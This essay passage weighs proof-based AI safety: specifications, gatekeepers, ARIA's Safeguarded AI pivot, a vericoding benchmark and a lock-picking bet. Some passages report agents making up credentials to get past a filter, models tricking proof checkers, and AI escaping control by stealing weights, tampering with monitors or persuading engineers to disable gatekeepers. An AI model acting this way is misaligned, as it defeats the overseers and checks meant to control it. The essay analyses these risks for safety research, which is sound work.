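Even a perfect world model would be useless without a specification. For the tank, the specification is one number. For a chatbot, it might be a rule against giving harmful advice, but people disagree about what counts as harm, and the same advice can help one person and injure another. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against giving advice the AI believes to be harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a model, which nobody has. They also warn against substituting a proxy for harm that is easier to measure, because it may work well in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system optimises for it. An AI that had to minimise complaints, for example, might learn to give bad advice that nobody traces back to it.

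Ammann gives several replies, which work well for a power station but not for a chatbot. A specification need not describe everything people value, since it can just list states that a particular system must avoid. If there is a good enough backup controller, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over. Other AI systems could look for gaps in a draft specification by generating surprising cases that it allows. And because the specification is explicit, outsiders can read it and object.

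Roads are an intermediate case, because nobody can predict how the people on them will behave. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* therefore specifies only what the car itself does. It uses an existing set of formal rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for how a car must drive to avoid causing an accident. An unverified AI system drives the car, while a simpler program with a proof restricts it to actions the rules permit. If the sensors are right, other drivers obey the law and no pedestrian jumps out too close for the car to stop, a car that follows the rules will not cause a crash. Another driver can still run into it.

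This definition of safety is sensible and close to the one people use for human drivers, but it leaves a good deal unproved. The post relies on conventional reliability engineering to estimate how often the sensors fail, so the result for the whole car is a probability rather than a proof. That estimate has to include how often the car's neural network misses a pedestrian.

The post suggests that the same approach could stop an AI from helping someone make a biological weapon. Helping a terrorist is already illegal for people, so the specification could follow the law and require the AI to refuse whenever it is in doubt. But while a rule for safe driving concerns distances and speeds, a rule against assistance has to identify assistance in text. The post itself calls formalising such a rule "obviously difficult".

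Manipulation is even harder to rule out. A critic commenting on Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Someone else tried to answer with Ammann's own defence against hidden messages. If an AI must prove that its answer is correct and is the only correct answer, it can only give that answer or decline, so each time it can convey at most one bit of information of its own choosing. One could then assume that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N bits, and let people use the AI at most N times.

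The scheme is ingenious, and it does provide a specification. But its inventor admitted that nobody knows a safe value for N. A thousand uses would convey up to a thousand bits, enough for about 125 characters of plain text. The inventor also admitted that an AI might leak extra information through how long it takes to answer. A system that can only give the unique answer to a formal question also can't hold a conversation.

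The objection therefore holds for chatbots, and the main defenders of the approach accept it. Present tools cannot prove a chatbot safe. Such a proof may be impossible even in principle if words like "harm" have no precise boundary to formalise, though a very cautious specification could avoid the borderline cases by making the chatbot refuse most requests.

Hatfield-Dodds responded to this concession by complaining that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and about the dangers of near-future general AI when they argue that it is important. He conceded that the two arguments often came from different people. Ammann answered that each application may be narrow, but the same methods could produce a great many of them, which would make the approach valuable in many industries. Even a large number of such applications, such as gatekeepers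 for power stations, would not cover someone asking a general-purpose chatbot for advice.

### Competing with systems that skip the proofs

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also argues that verified software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He is happy to use verified software where it performs better, but he expects some tasks to be left for neural networks, and somebody will have to deal with the risks of using them.

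Tegmark and Omohundro disagree because they separate learning from execution. They argue that neural networks are unusually good at learning because a computer can improve them through many small adjustments, but that a trained network is only one way of carrying out a calculation. If someone can extract the algorithm it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, they argue, that code could run as well or better and be far easier to verify.

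The argument depends on whether a network's knowledge can be extracted and written as code. A person can recognise a friend's face without being able to write down how, and a network's knowledge may be similar. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need to reach human level before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. They suggest having a second AI system study the first one's network instead. In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark conjectured that the share of knowledge people can extract grows as networks become more intelligent. If he is right, extraction will get easier as AI gets more dangerous, but a company choosing between a working network and a rewritten one needs stronger evidence than a conjecture.

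Omohundro's better reply is that developers can use gatekeepers without giving up machine learning. They would still have to model the world, and the gatekeeper would block some useful actions. In the tank, u = 3 would have been safe whenever w was zero or below, which is about half the time if disturbances are equally likely in both directions. A rival without a gatekeeper can therefore heat its tank faster. A tighter model would remove this disadvantage, but better provers would not. If the engineers could show that w never exceeds 0.1, the gatekeeper could allow u up to 2.9.

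Dalrymple and colleagues also expect modelling to take less effort over time, because developers could reuse a specification and a world model for each new AI system. This is plausible for a power grid that changes slowly, but less so for a market in which other companies' AI systems keep changing how everyone behaves, since the model would need constant revision.

Hatfield-Dodds also worries that even a company that builds only tools, with no goals or ability to act on their own, would not keep them that way for long. A user could ask the tool what a robot should do next, feed its answer to the robot, and repeat. He says the only difference between a tool and an agent is then "a trivial for-loop". Omohundro accepts that people could do this and concludes that gatekeepers must protect the things an agent might damage, wherever the agent came from. He thinks this would be simpler if dangerous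 AI needed enormous data centres that governments could regulate, but he suspects models small enough for a phone may be able to cause harm.

Provably safe AI could require society to replace a great deal of equipment. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023, and ask whether human survival might be worth $1 trillion or even $50 trillion. Few people would call that a bad price for survival, but they would want to know how likely the spending was to achieve it and whether every major country would join in. Hatfield-Dodds's objection supports the claim that provably safe AI is too expensive to compete, at least while gatekeepers are optional. The advocates' hope of replacing neural networks with verified code is more open to the objection that the code would arrive too late.

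Dickson thinks guarantees about the physical world would also come too late. He accepts that AI is getting better at proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon be able to build the models and specifications. Ammann thinks the early signs are good and cites WorldCoder, a system that writes world models as programs. She would let AI suggest parts of a model but keep people in charge of the whole, since a misaligned AI could otherwise introduce an error on purpose. That precaution makes sense, though it limits how much AI can speed up the work.

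### Where both sides expect proofs to work

Nobody in this dispute objects to proving things about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours AI tools that produce verified programs, and Dickson wants people to keep developing code verification for the most powerful AI systems. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a good example of a gatekeeper made entirely of software. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a small framework that connects a language model to the tools it can use, such as files and network connections.

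In their proof, the AI is a procedure with no contents that may return any action of the permitted type. They show that, whatever it returns, the framework produces only effects that the policy allows. This corresponds to letting u be anything and proving that the gatekeeper never passes a bad u. The proof covers every action in advance, so the AI does not have to supply a new proof each time. There is also nothing quite like w to estimate, because the framework is a program whose source code specifies what it will do.

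The guarantee holds only if every effect the AI can have on the outside passes through the framework. Moon and Varshney exclude bugs in the operating system and the hardware, and recommend ordinary isolation as a second layer. They cite a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. An incomplete barrier can be much weaker than it looks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a filter that caught 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but one group of agents made up credentials to get round the paths it had blocked. The survey also warns that experts have to write the formal safety rules, and cannot do so for every area in which people use agents.

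Hatfield-Dodds describes the approach as suited to well-understood, closed domains. Ammann suggests control problems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but excludes systems that have chaotic dynamics or depend on what particular individuals do. A grid operator can predict the total demand of a million households fairly well without knowing how much any one of them will use. But a supply chain may depend on whether one minister closes a border, so critics might accept that the approach suits grids and doubt that it suits supply chains.

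Nobody seems to have estimated how much of the danger from AI these domains cover. The critic who asked about psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI could do only tasks with provable, unique answers. That number would be useful, but it would not measure how much of the danger is covered, because a small part of the economy could account for much of the risk.

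Some dangers from AI require an action through a computer, so a verified framework could block them if it covered every route. Moon and Varshney list several: unauthorised network connections, theft of a model's weights, irreversible payments, destruction of files, and interference with the systems that monitor or train an AI. These include most of the early steps in stories about an AI escaping human control. Better software security may also matter to AI safety because, if a hostile government steals a company's safe and powerful AI, the company's work on safety may count for little. Some commenters on Ammann's post nevertheless doubted that it was really an AI safety agenda.

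Proofs could prevent some attacks on power and water systems, namely those that come through software or push a well-understood machine beyond its limits. A verified DNA machine could block one route to a biological weapon, provided that the attacker had no access to an unverified one. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception, and Ammann does not claim to contain an AI that can discover and exploit new physics. Both sides therefore accept that proofs could cover much of what AI systems do through computers, less of what they do through machines, and almost nothing of what they do by talking to people, since an AI could persuade an engineer to switch off the gatekeeper without sending a forbidden command.

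## What attempts since 2024 have shown

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is the closest thing to a test of the two explanations. People who knew formal methods ran it, with £59 million in funding. If ignorance among funders had been the only obstacle, we would expect them to make progress with ambitious uses of proof as well as narrow ones. The programme was planned to run from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, but they changed the plan less than halfway through.

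### Three objections and a demonstration for each

In the programme's original thesis, ARIA said that quantitative safety guarantees got so little research, even by the standards of AI safety, because people commonly considered them "either impossible or impracticable". They thought the approach would not work, or would take too long and offer too little compared with using frontier models (the most advanced AI models) directly. This is close to the feasibility explanation, and it comes from supporters of the approach, who might have preferred to blame ignorance. But ARIA did not say who held these opinions or how much they knew, and someone who has barely heard of proof assistants could hold them too.

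ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas and aimed each at one objection.

| Technical area | Objection | What ARIA wanted to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (TA1) | Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians model power grids, epidemics and similar systems, with a language and a checker for proofs |
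| Machine learning (TA2) | Training an AI system that provably meets a specification would not be competitive | A learned controller, in simulation, that has proven bounds on its risk and still outperforms controllers without them |
| Applications (TA3) | Nobody would use such systems, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI | An organisation that relies on one in production |

The models built with the scaffolding had to work together. ARIA gave the example of a lockdown, which changes the demand for electricity, so an epidemic model should be able to pass its results to a model of the grid. ARIA planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, for the machine learning area.

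ARIA put numbers on the scepticism it hoped to overcome. In a simple model of whether rival developers would cooperate, it assumed that people expected the approach to need 30 years of research and to yield 3 per cent of the profit of unconstrained AI. It assumed that a successful programme would shift those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, and that the true figures were 10 years and 20 per cent. None of these figures came from a survey. But ARIA plans to win people over with a demonstration, so it evidently thinks their doubts are a large part of the problem.

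### The change of course

ARIA ended the machine learning area shortly before the deadline for full proposals. It had offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write them. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple says he told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and Dalrymple quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

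His reason was that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected when he designed the programme. The last four or five had all surprised him, and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, had also measured greater abilities than expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop. ARIA would focus on the tools instead, and extend them beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents.

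Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires and now send many of them over the internet, where attackers can reach them. He also pointed out that feedback comes much faster in information technology than elsewhere, which matters if AI will change society soon. He hoped that AI companies would train their models on the programme's tools, because a model can sometimes pass a set of test cases without solving the problem, which is much harder when a checker requires a proof for every case.

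In 2026 ARIA also cancelled its next round of funding for applications to physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. But it had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might stay out of general release, which it now considered false. If anyone can use a powerful model without a gatekeeper, a good gatekeeper for a power grid does less to reduce the overall risk. Existing projects, such as the one on medicine supply chains, would run to their planned end.

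Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, then became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as a technical adviser. In the second thesis, published under her name in May 2026, ARIA says the £18 million has gone to tooling. It repeats the point about faster AI progress and adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The original hope was that powerful AI would operate only behind gatekeepers. ARIA now aims to make society more resilient to AI that operates without them, starting with cybersecurity. It still wants to move on to transport, energy and medical devices as the tools mature.

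The second thesis also suggests an approach for cases where an ordinary proof may be out of reach, such as showing that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Suppose a controller moves the temperature of a tank halfway towards its target every minute, and let V be the square of the distance from the target. V falls to a quarter of its previous value each minute, so the temperature keeps getting closer to the target. Engineers call a quantity like V a Lyapunov function. Nobody could write one by hand for a large grid with a neural controller, but an AI might train a second network to compute one, and a checker could then confirm that its value always falls. Checking the function is much easier than finding it, but it still requires a proof about a neural network over a whole region of states, and the result applies to the real grid only if the model of the grid is right.

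### Dalrymple's later account

Dalrymple spoke more frankly about the original strategy in July 2026, in the *Alignment with Awakening* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In 2022 he had predicted that the work would take five to ten years, finishing between 2027 and 2032. Many people thought this absurdly quick, and the AI researcher Connor Leahy told him it would take 30 to 60 years. By 2026 Dalrymple thought even five to ten years was too slow. He said that to prevent the deployment of a dangerous superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), the methods would already need to have been ready.

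When the host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether he still thought the plan technically feasible, he said he did, and that by "feasible" he had meant politically feasible. From 2022 to 2025 he had assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI only in ways like this. He dropped that assumption partly because Reuters had reported a huge Chinese effort to do without ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. If China's leaders think the effort will succeed, they have less reason to agree to a slowdown. He also thought the perceived risk from AI had been falling since about 2024, which gave companies and governments less reason to cooperate.

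His new plan relies on many AI systems sharing human aims. Those systems would use the tools to prove things to one another, and so form a coalition strong enough to contain rogue AI. Needing AI systems that deserve some trust is a large change from the original plan, which was for people who could not trust AI.

Dalrymple was also more specific about what proof could do if governments did pause AI development. People could keep a superintelligence in a sealed system and give it only problems with one right answer, as in Ammann's defence against hidden messages. For instance, they might ask for the design of a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency, and add perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, until only one design could be best. He called this restriction severe and guessed that such tasks account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. That guess is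 a tentative answer to the critic of Ammann's post who asked how much economically valuable work would remain.

He thought the world model would be feasible too, but the work he described would need "many thousands or hundreds of thousands of human scientists" to audit, with help from AI, a formal account of the science behind the world's infrastructure. Employing 10,000 of them for two years at £100,000 a year each would cost £2 billion, about 34 times ARIA's budget for the whole programme. The result would let someone prove, for example, that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent, but it would not forecast the weather years ahead.

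On biology, he would verify that an automated factory can make only protective masks, which is a claim about machinery. This avoids the claim Hatfield-Dodds had attacked, that one can verify a genetic sequence is harmless.

Dalrymple said that ARIA had so far funded mostly theory. He expected a document of several hundred pages on the mathematics of large world models to appear in September, and programmers had begun work on a new proof assistant that doubles as a shared database. Nobody could use the modelling tools yet, but he thought useful ones would exist at the end of 2027, as originally planned. In its cybersecurity work, ARIA is inviting more teams to build verified components in eight-week cycles while a separate group tries to break them. Those attacks should provide better evidence than any thesis, but only about software.

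### Whether the approach failed, was late or found a better use

ARIA says that AI progress overtook one part of the plan and made another more urgent. This is consistent with its decision to move the £18 million within the programme without cutting the total. However, this explanation comes entirely from people who worked on the programme, and any agency that cancels a contract would rather cite changed circumstances than say the idea was bad.

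Labenz, an outsider, discussed the approach but not the cancellations. He accepted that Amazon could prove that one customer's program cannot interfere with another's. But he had never understood how such proofs would lead to protection for society as a whole, and he suspected that a world model only moved his uncertainty elsewhere. Dalrymple replied to the point about society that cyberattacks are currently the main route for a rogue AI, and that defenders can fully block them, unlike other attacks. If he is right, a few proofs about software could matter a great deal.

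A sceptic might add that ARIA ended up working on verified software, which Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson had always accepted, and postponed work on the physical systems they had doubted. ARIA has published nothing that shows whether objections like theirs influenced that choice.

No technical failure caused the change, as far as anyone has disclosed. ARIA stopped the machine learning area before the main work started, so nobody found out whether a learned controller with proven bounds would outperform an uncertified one. It also cancelled the funding most likely to lead to a gatekeeper in production. Two of the three objections in the original thesis are therefore about as open as they were in 2024, and the programme provides little evidence that the approach is technically impossible. It provides more evidence that the approach would come too late, because Dalrymple, who had made the optimistic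 forecast, now agrees with that objection to the original strategy.

The evidence for the training explanation is mixed. As it predicts, a programme run by people with knowledge of formal methods gave proof-based safety far more money than other funders had. But the same people then moved money away from the ambitious uses, so better-informed funders elsewhere might also have paid for verified software and been cautious about the rest. This is what one would expect if informed judgement guided funding. However, the programme's funding decisions rested mostly on judgements about the speed of AI progress and relations with China, and training in formal methods is little help with either.

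### AI systems that write code and proof together

Progress on proofs is easier to measure. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can write programs together with proofs of correctness. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a user describes a program in English and gets code with no guarantee that it is correct. The paper's thirteen authors include Tegmark, who advocates the ambitious proposals, and Dougherty, who doubts many of them.

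They collected 12,504 formal specifications from programming puzzles, software documentation and earlier tests, and used AI to translate many of them between the languages Dafny, Lean and Verus (which is for verifying Rust programs). One task is to add two binary numbers, given as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the output to be a list of 0s and 1s whose value equals the sum of the inputs, but it doesn't include a method for adding them. The model has to write the program and the proof, and the language's own checker accepts or rejects them. After a rejection, the model sees the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

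The models could cheat, for example by telling the checker to assume something false, which would let it prove anything. The researchers blocked the tricks they knew of and stopped the models from changing the specification. They tested nine general-purpose models from 2025 with no special training. The hardest tasks, including the binary addition, came from BigNum, a library for arithmetic on large numbers.

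| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models | BigNum tasks solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| Verus (Rust) | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% | 4.8% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |

The success rates of 82, 44 and 27 per cent that Tegmark gave in his November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, count every task that at least one of nine models solved. Someone with access to all nine models could get those results, because the checker identifies the correct answer. In most tests this way of counting would be generous, because a user wouldn't know which of the nine answers to believe.

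His claim that automatic verification improved from 68 to 96 per cent in a year is less fair. The figures are for an easier task, in which the model gets a finished program and only has to help prove it correct. The 68 per cent was one model's score in June 2024, while the 96 per cent combines several models. The best single model in 2025 scored 89 per cent. That is still fast progress, since the failure rate fell from 32 to 11 per cent.

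The gap between Dafny and Verus arises partly because whole numbers in Dafny have no upper limit, while a proof in Verus has to deal with the limited numbers of a real machine, as in the program that added up correctly to 65,535 and then went wrong. Some of Dafny's 82 per cent comes from leaving out this difficulty, which an engineer would have to face. In Lean, the models' training had probably prepared them better for mathematics than for proofs about programs.

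Most tasks in the vericoding test need fewer than 100 lines of code. ARIA cites a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own, but without proofs. ARIA argues that verification has not kept pace with AI's ability to write code. These two figures illustrate the gap, though the vericoding test used older models.

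Researchers are now trying larger problems. Tegmark's group is verifying the messaging app Signal. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding tasks and Dalek Bench, where a model must complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing body of code. The Dalek Bench tasks are closer to an engineer's daily work than a one-page puzzle is. In 2026, the specialist who directed many AI agents and the two researchers whose coding assistant wrote Vibecheck got substantial results, but they already knew the subject well.

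AI has also made rapid progress in pure mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues report that a system called Seed-Prover scored 99.6 per cent on a standard set of formal problems, up from a best score of 50 per cent in mid-2024. With a companion geometry program, it also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

These results weaken objections based on the labour of writing proofs, such as the 20 person-years spent on seL4's proof. They also make a lack of training in formal methods less of an obstacle for anyone who wants verified code, though funders still need to know that this has become possible.

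### The work that remains after the proof

In the vericoding test, the models wrote the code and the proofs, and often had to find a suitable algorithm too. The researchers supplied the specifications. The models didn't need a world model, because tasks such as adding binary numbers don't involve predicting effects on people's health.

Even the supplied specifications were sometimes flawed. Bursuc and colleagues checked a sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the model had correctly proved something other than what the researchers intended. A rule against helping to make a weapon would be much harder to specify correctly than these ordinary programs, which had short specifications that people had already used in tests.

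Researchers are also beginning to work on this problem. *DafnyCert* (2026), for example, is about certifying how strong a Dafny specification is. A test of strength could catch the weak specification for the program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. But a strong specification can still be wrong. If it requires the output to be exactly n(n+1)/2 and the user wanted the sum of the squares, no measure of strength will reveal the mistake.

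AI that speeds up coding and proving helps most on projects where those tasks take most of the time. If specifying and modelling a piece of software takes 10 months and coding and proving it takes 90, AI that makes the coding and proving 100 times faster cuts the project from 100 months to 10.9. If a gatekeeper for a hospital needs 80 months of modelling and 20 of coding and proving, the same AI cuts the project only from 100 months to 80.2. AI may speed up modelling too, as ARIA hopes, but people would still have to audit the model. ARIA expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and it is funding ways for people to examine them.

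A program's source code already describes most of what the program will do, so engineers have much less to model than they would for a physical system. This gives ARIA a technical reason to begin with cybersecurity, apart from the threat of attacks. The new results do little to weaken Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson's objections about the physical world.

In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro expected AI to change both software and the physical world quickly. Their post *Provably Safe AI* described an optimistic scenario in which a model for writing verified code would appear in 2025 and the world's software flaws would rapidly disappear. AI has since become much better at writing verified code, but the flaws remain. To remove them, somebody also has to specify and replace all the existing programs, and the programs' owners have to want it done.

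### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's post also led to an unusually clear test of the approach in the physical world. One of its fourteen suggested projects was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail.

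A lock is a good choice because it is small and its parts obey well-understood mechanics, but someone must still specify what counts as picking. One reader asked about a shape-changing electronic key with pressure sensors. Another joked about a robot arm that takes the real key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Omohundro suggested physically separating the part that reads the key from the part that stores the right pattern, so that an attacker at the keyhole learns nothing. That could defeat many picking methods at once, though someone would still have to prove that the separation holds.

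Omohundro said he was "not into betting", so it was probably Goldhaber who accepted the bet, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three matching locks exist. He also wins if someone picks the lock. The other side wins if credible experts have tried and failed to pick it by the end of 2027, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON. The attackers may study the design beforehand, and the lock must work with at least a thousand different keys. If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or if no credible attempt takes place, each side gives half its stake to charity.

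At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who gives the lock more than about a 9 per cent chance. The person who took the bet later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent, so the odds were by then about fair or slightly against him. He had expected at least one project combining physical and computer security to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed things up. The bet is unlikely to have a final result before its first deadline, at the end of 2026.

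If Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet because nobody built a lock, his win will be weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible. A bet that applied only if someone registered an attempt would have been a better test of feasibility. He had offered to discuss that condition, but the final terms don't include it.

The absence of a lock is also weak evidence for the training explanation. It may be missing because few people know both lock design and formal methods. But the lock's supporters did know about proofs, and a prototype should cost far less than many AI safety grants. The supporters may have thought the modelling too hard, or had more urgent things to do.
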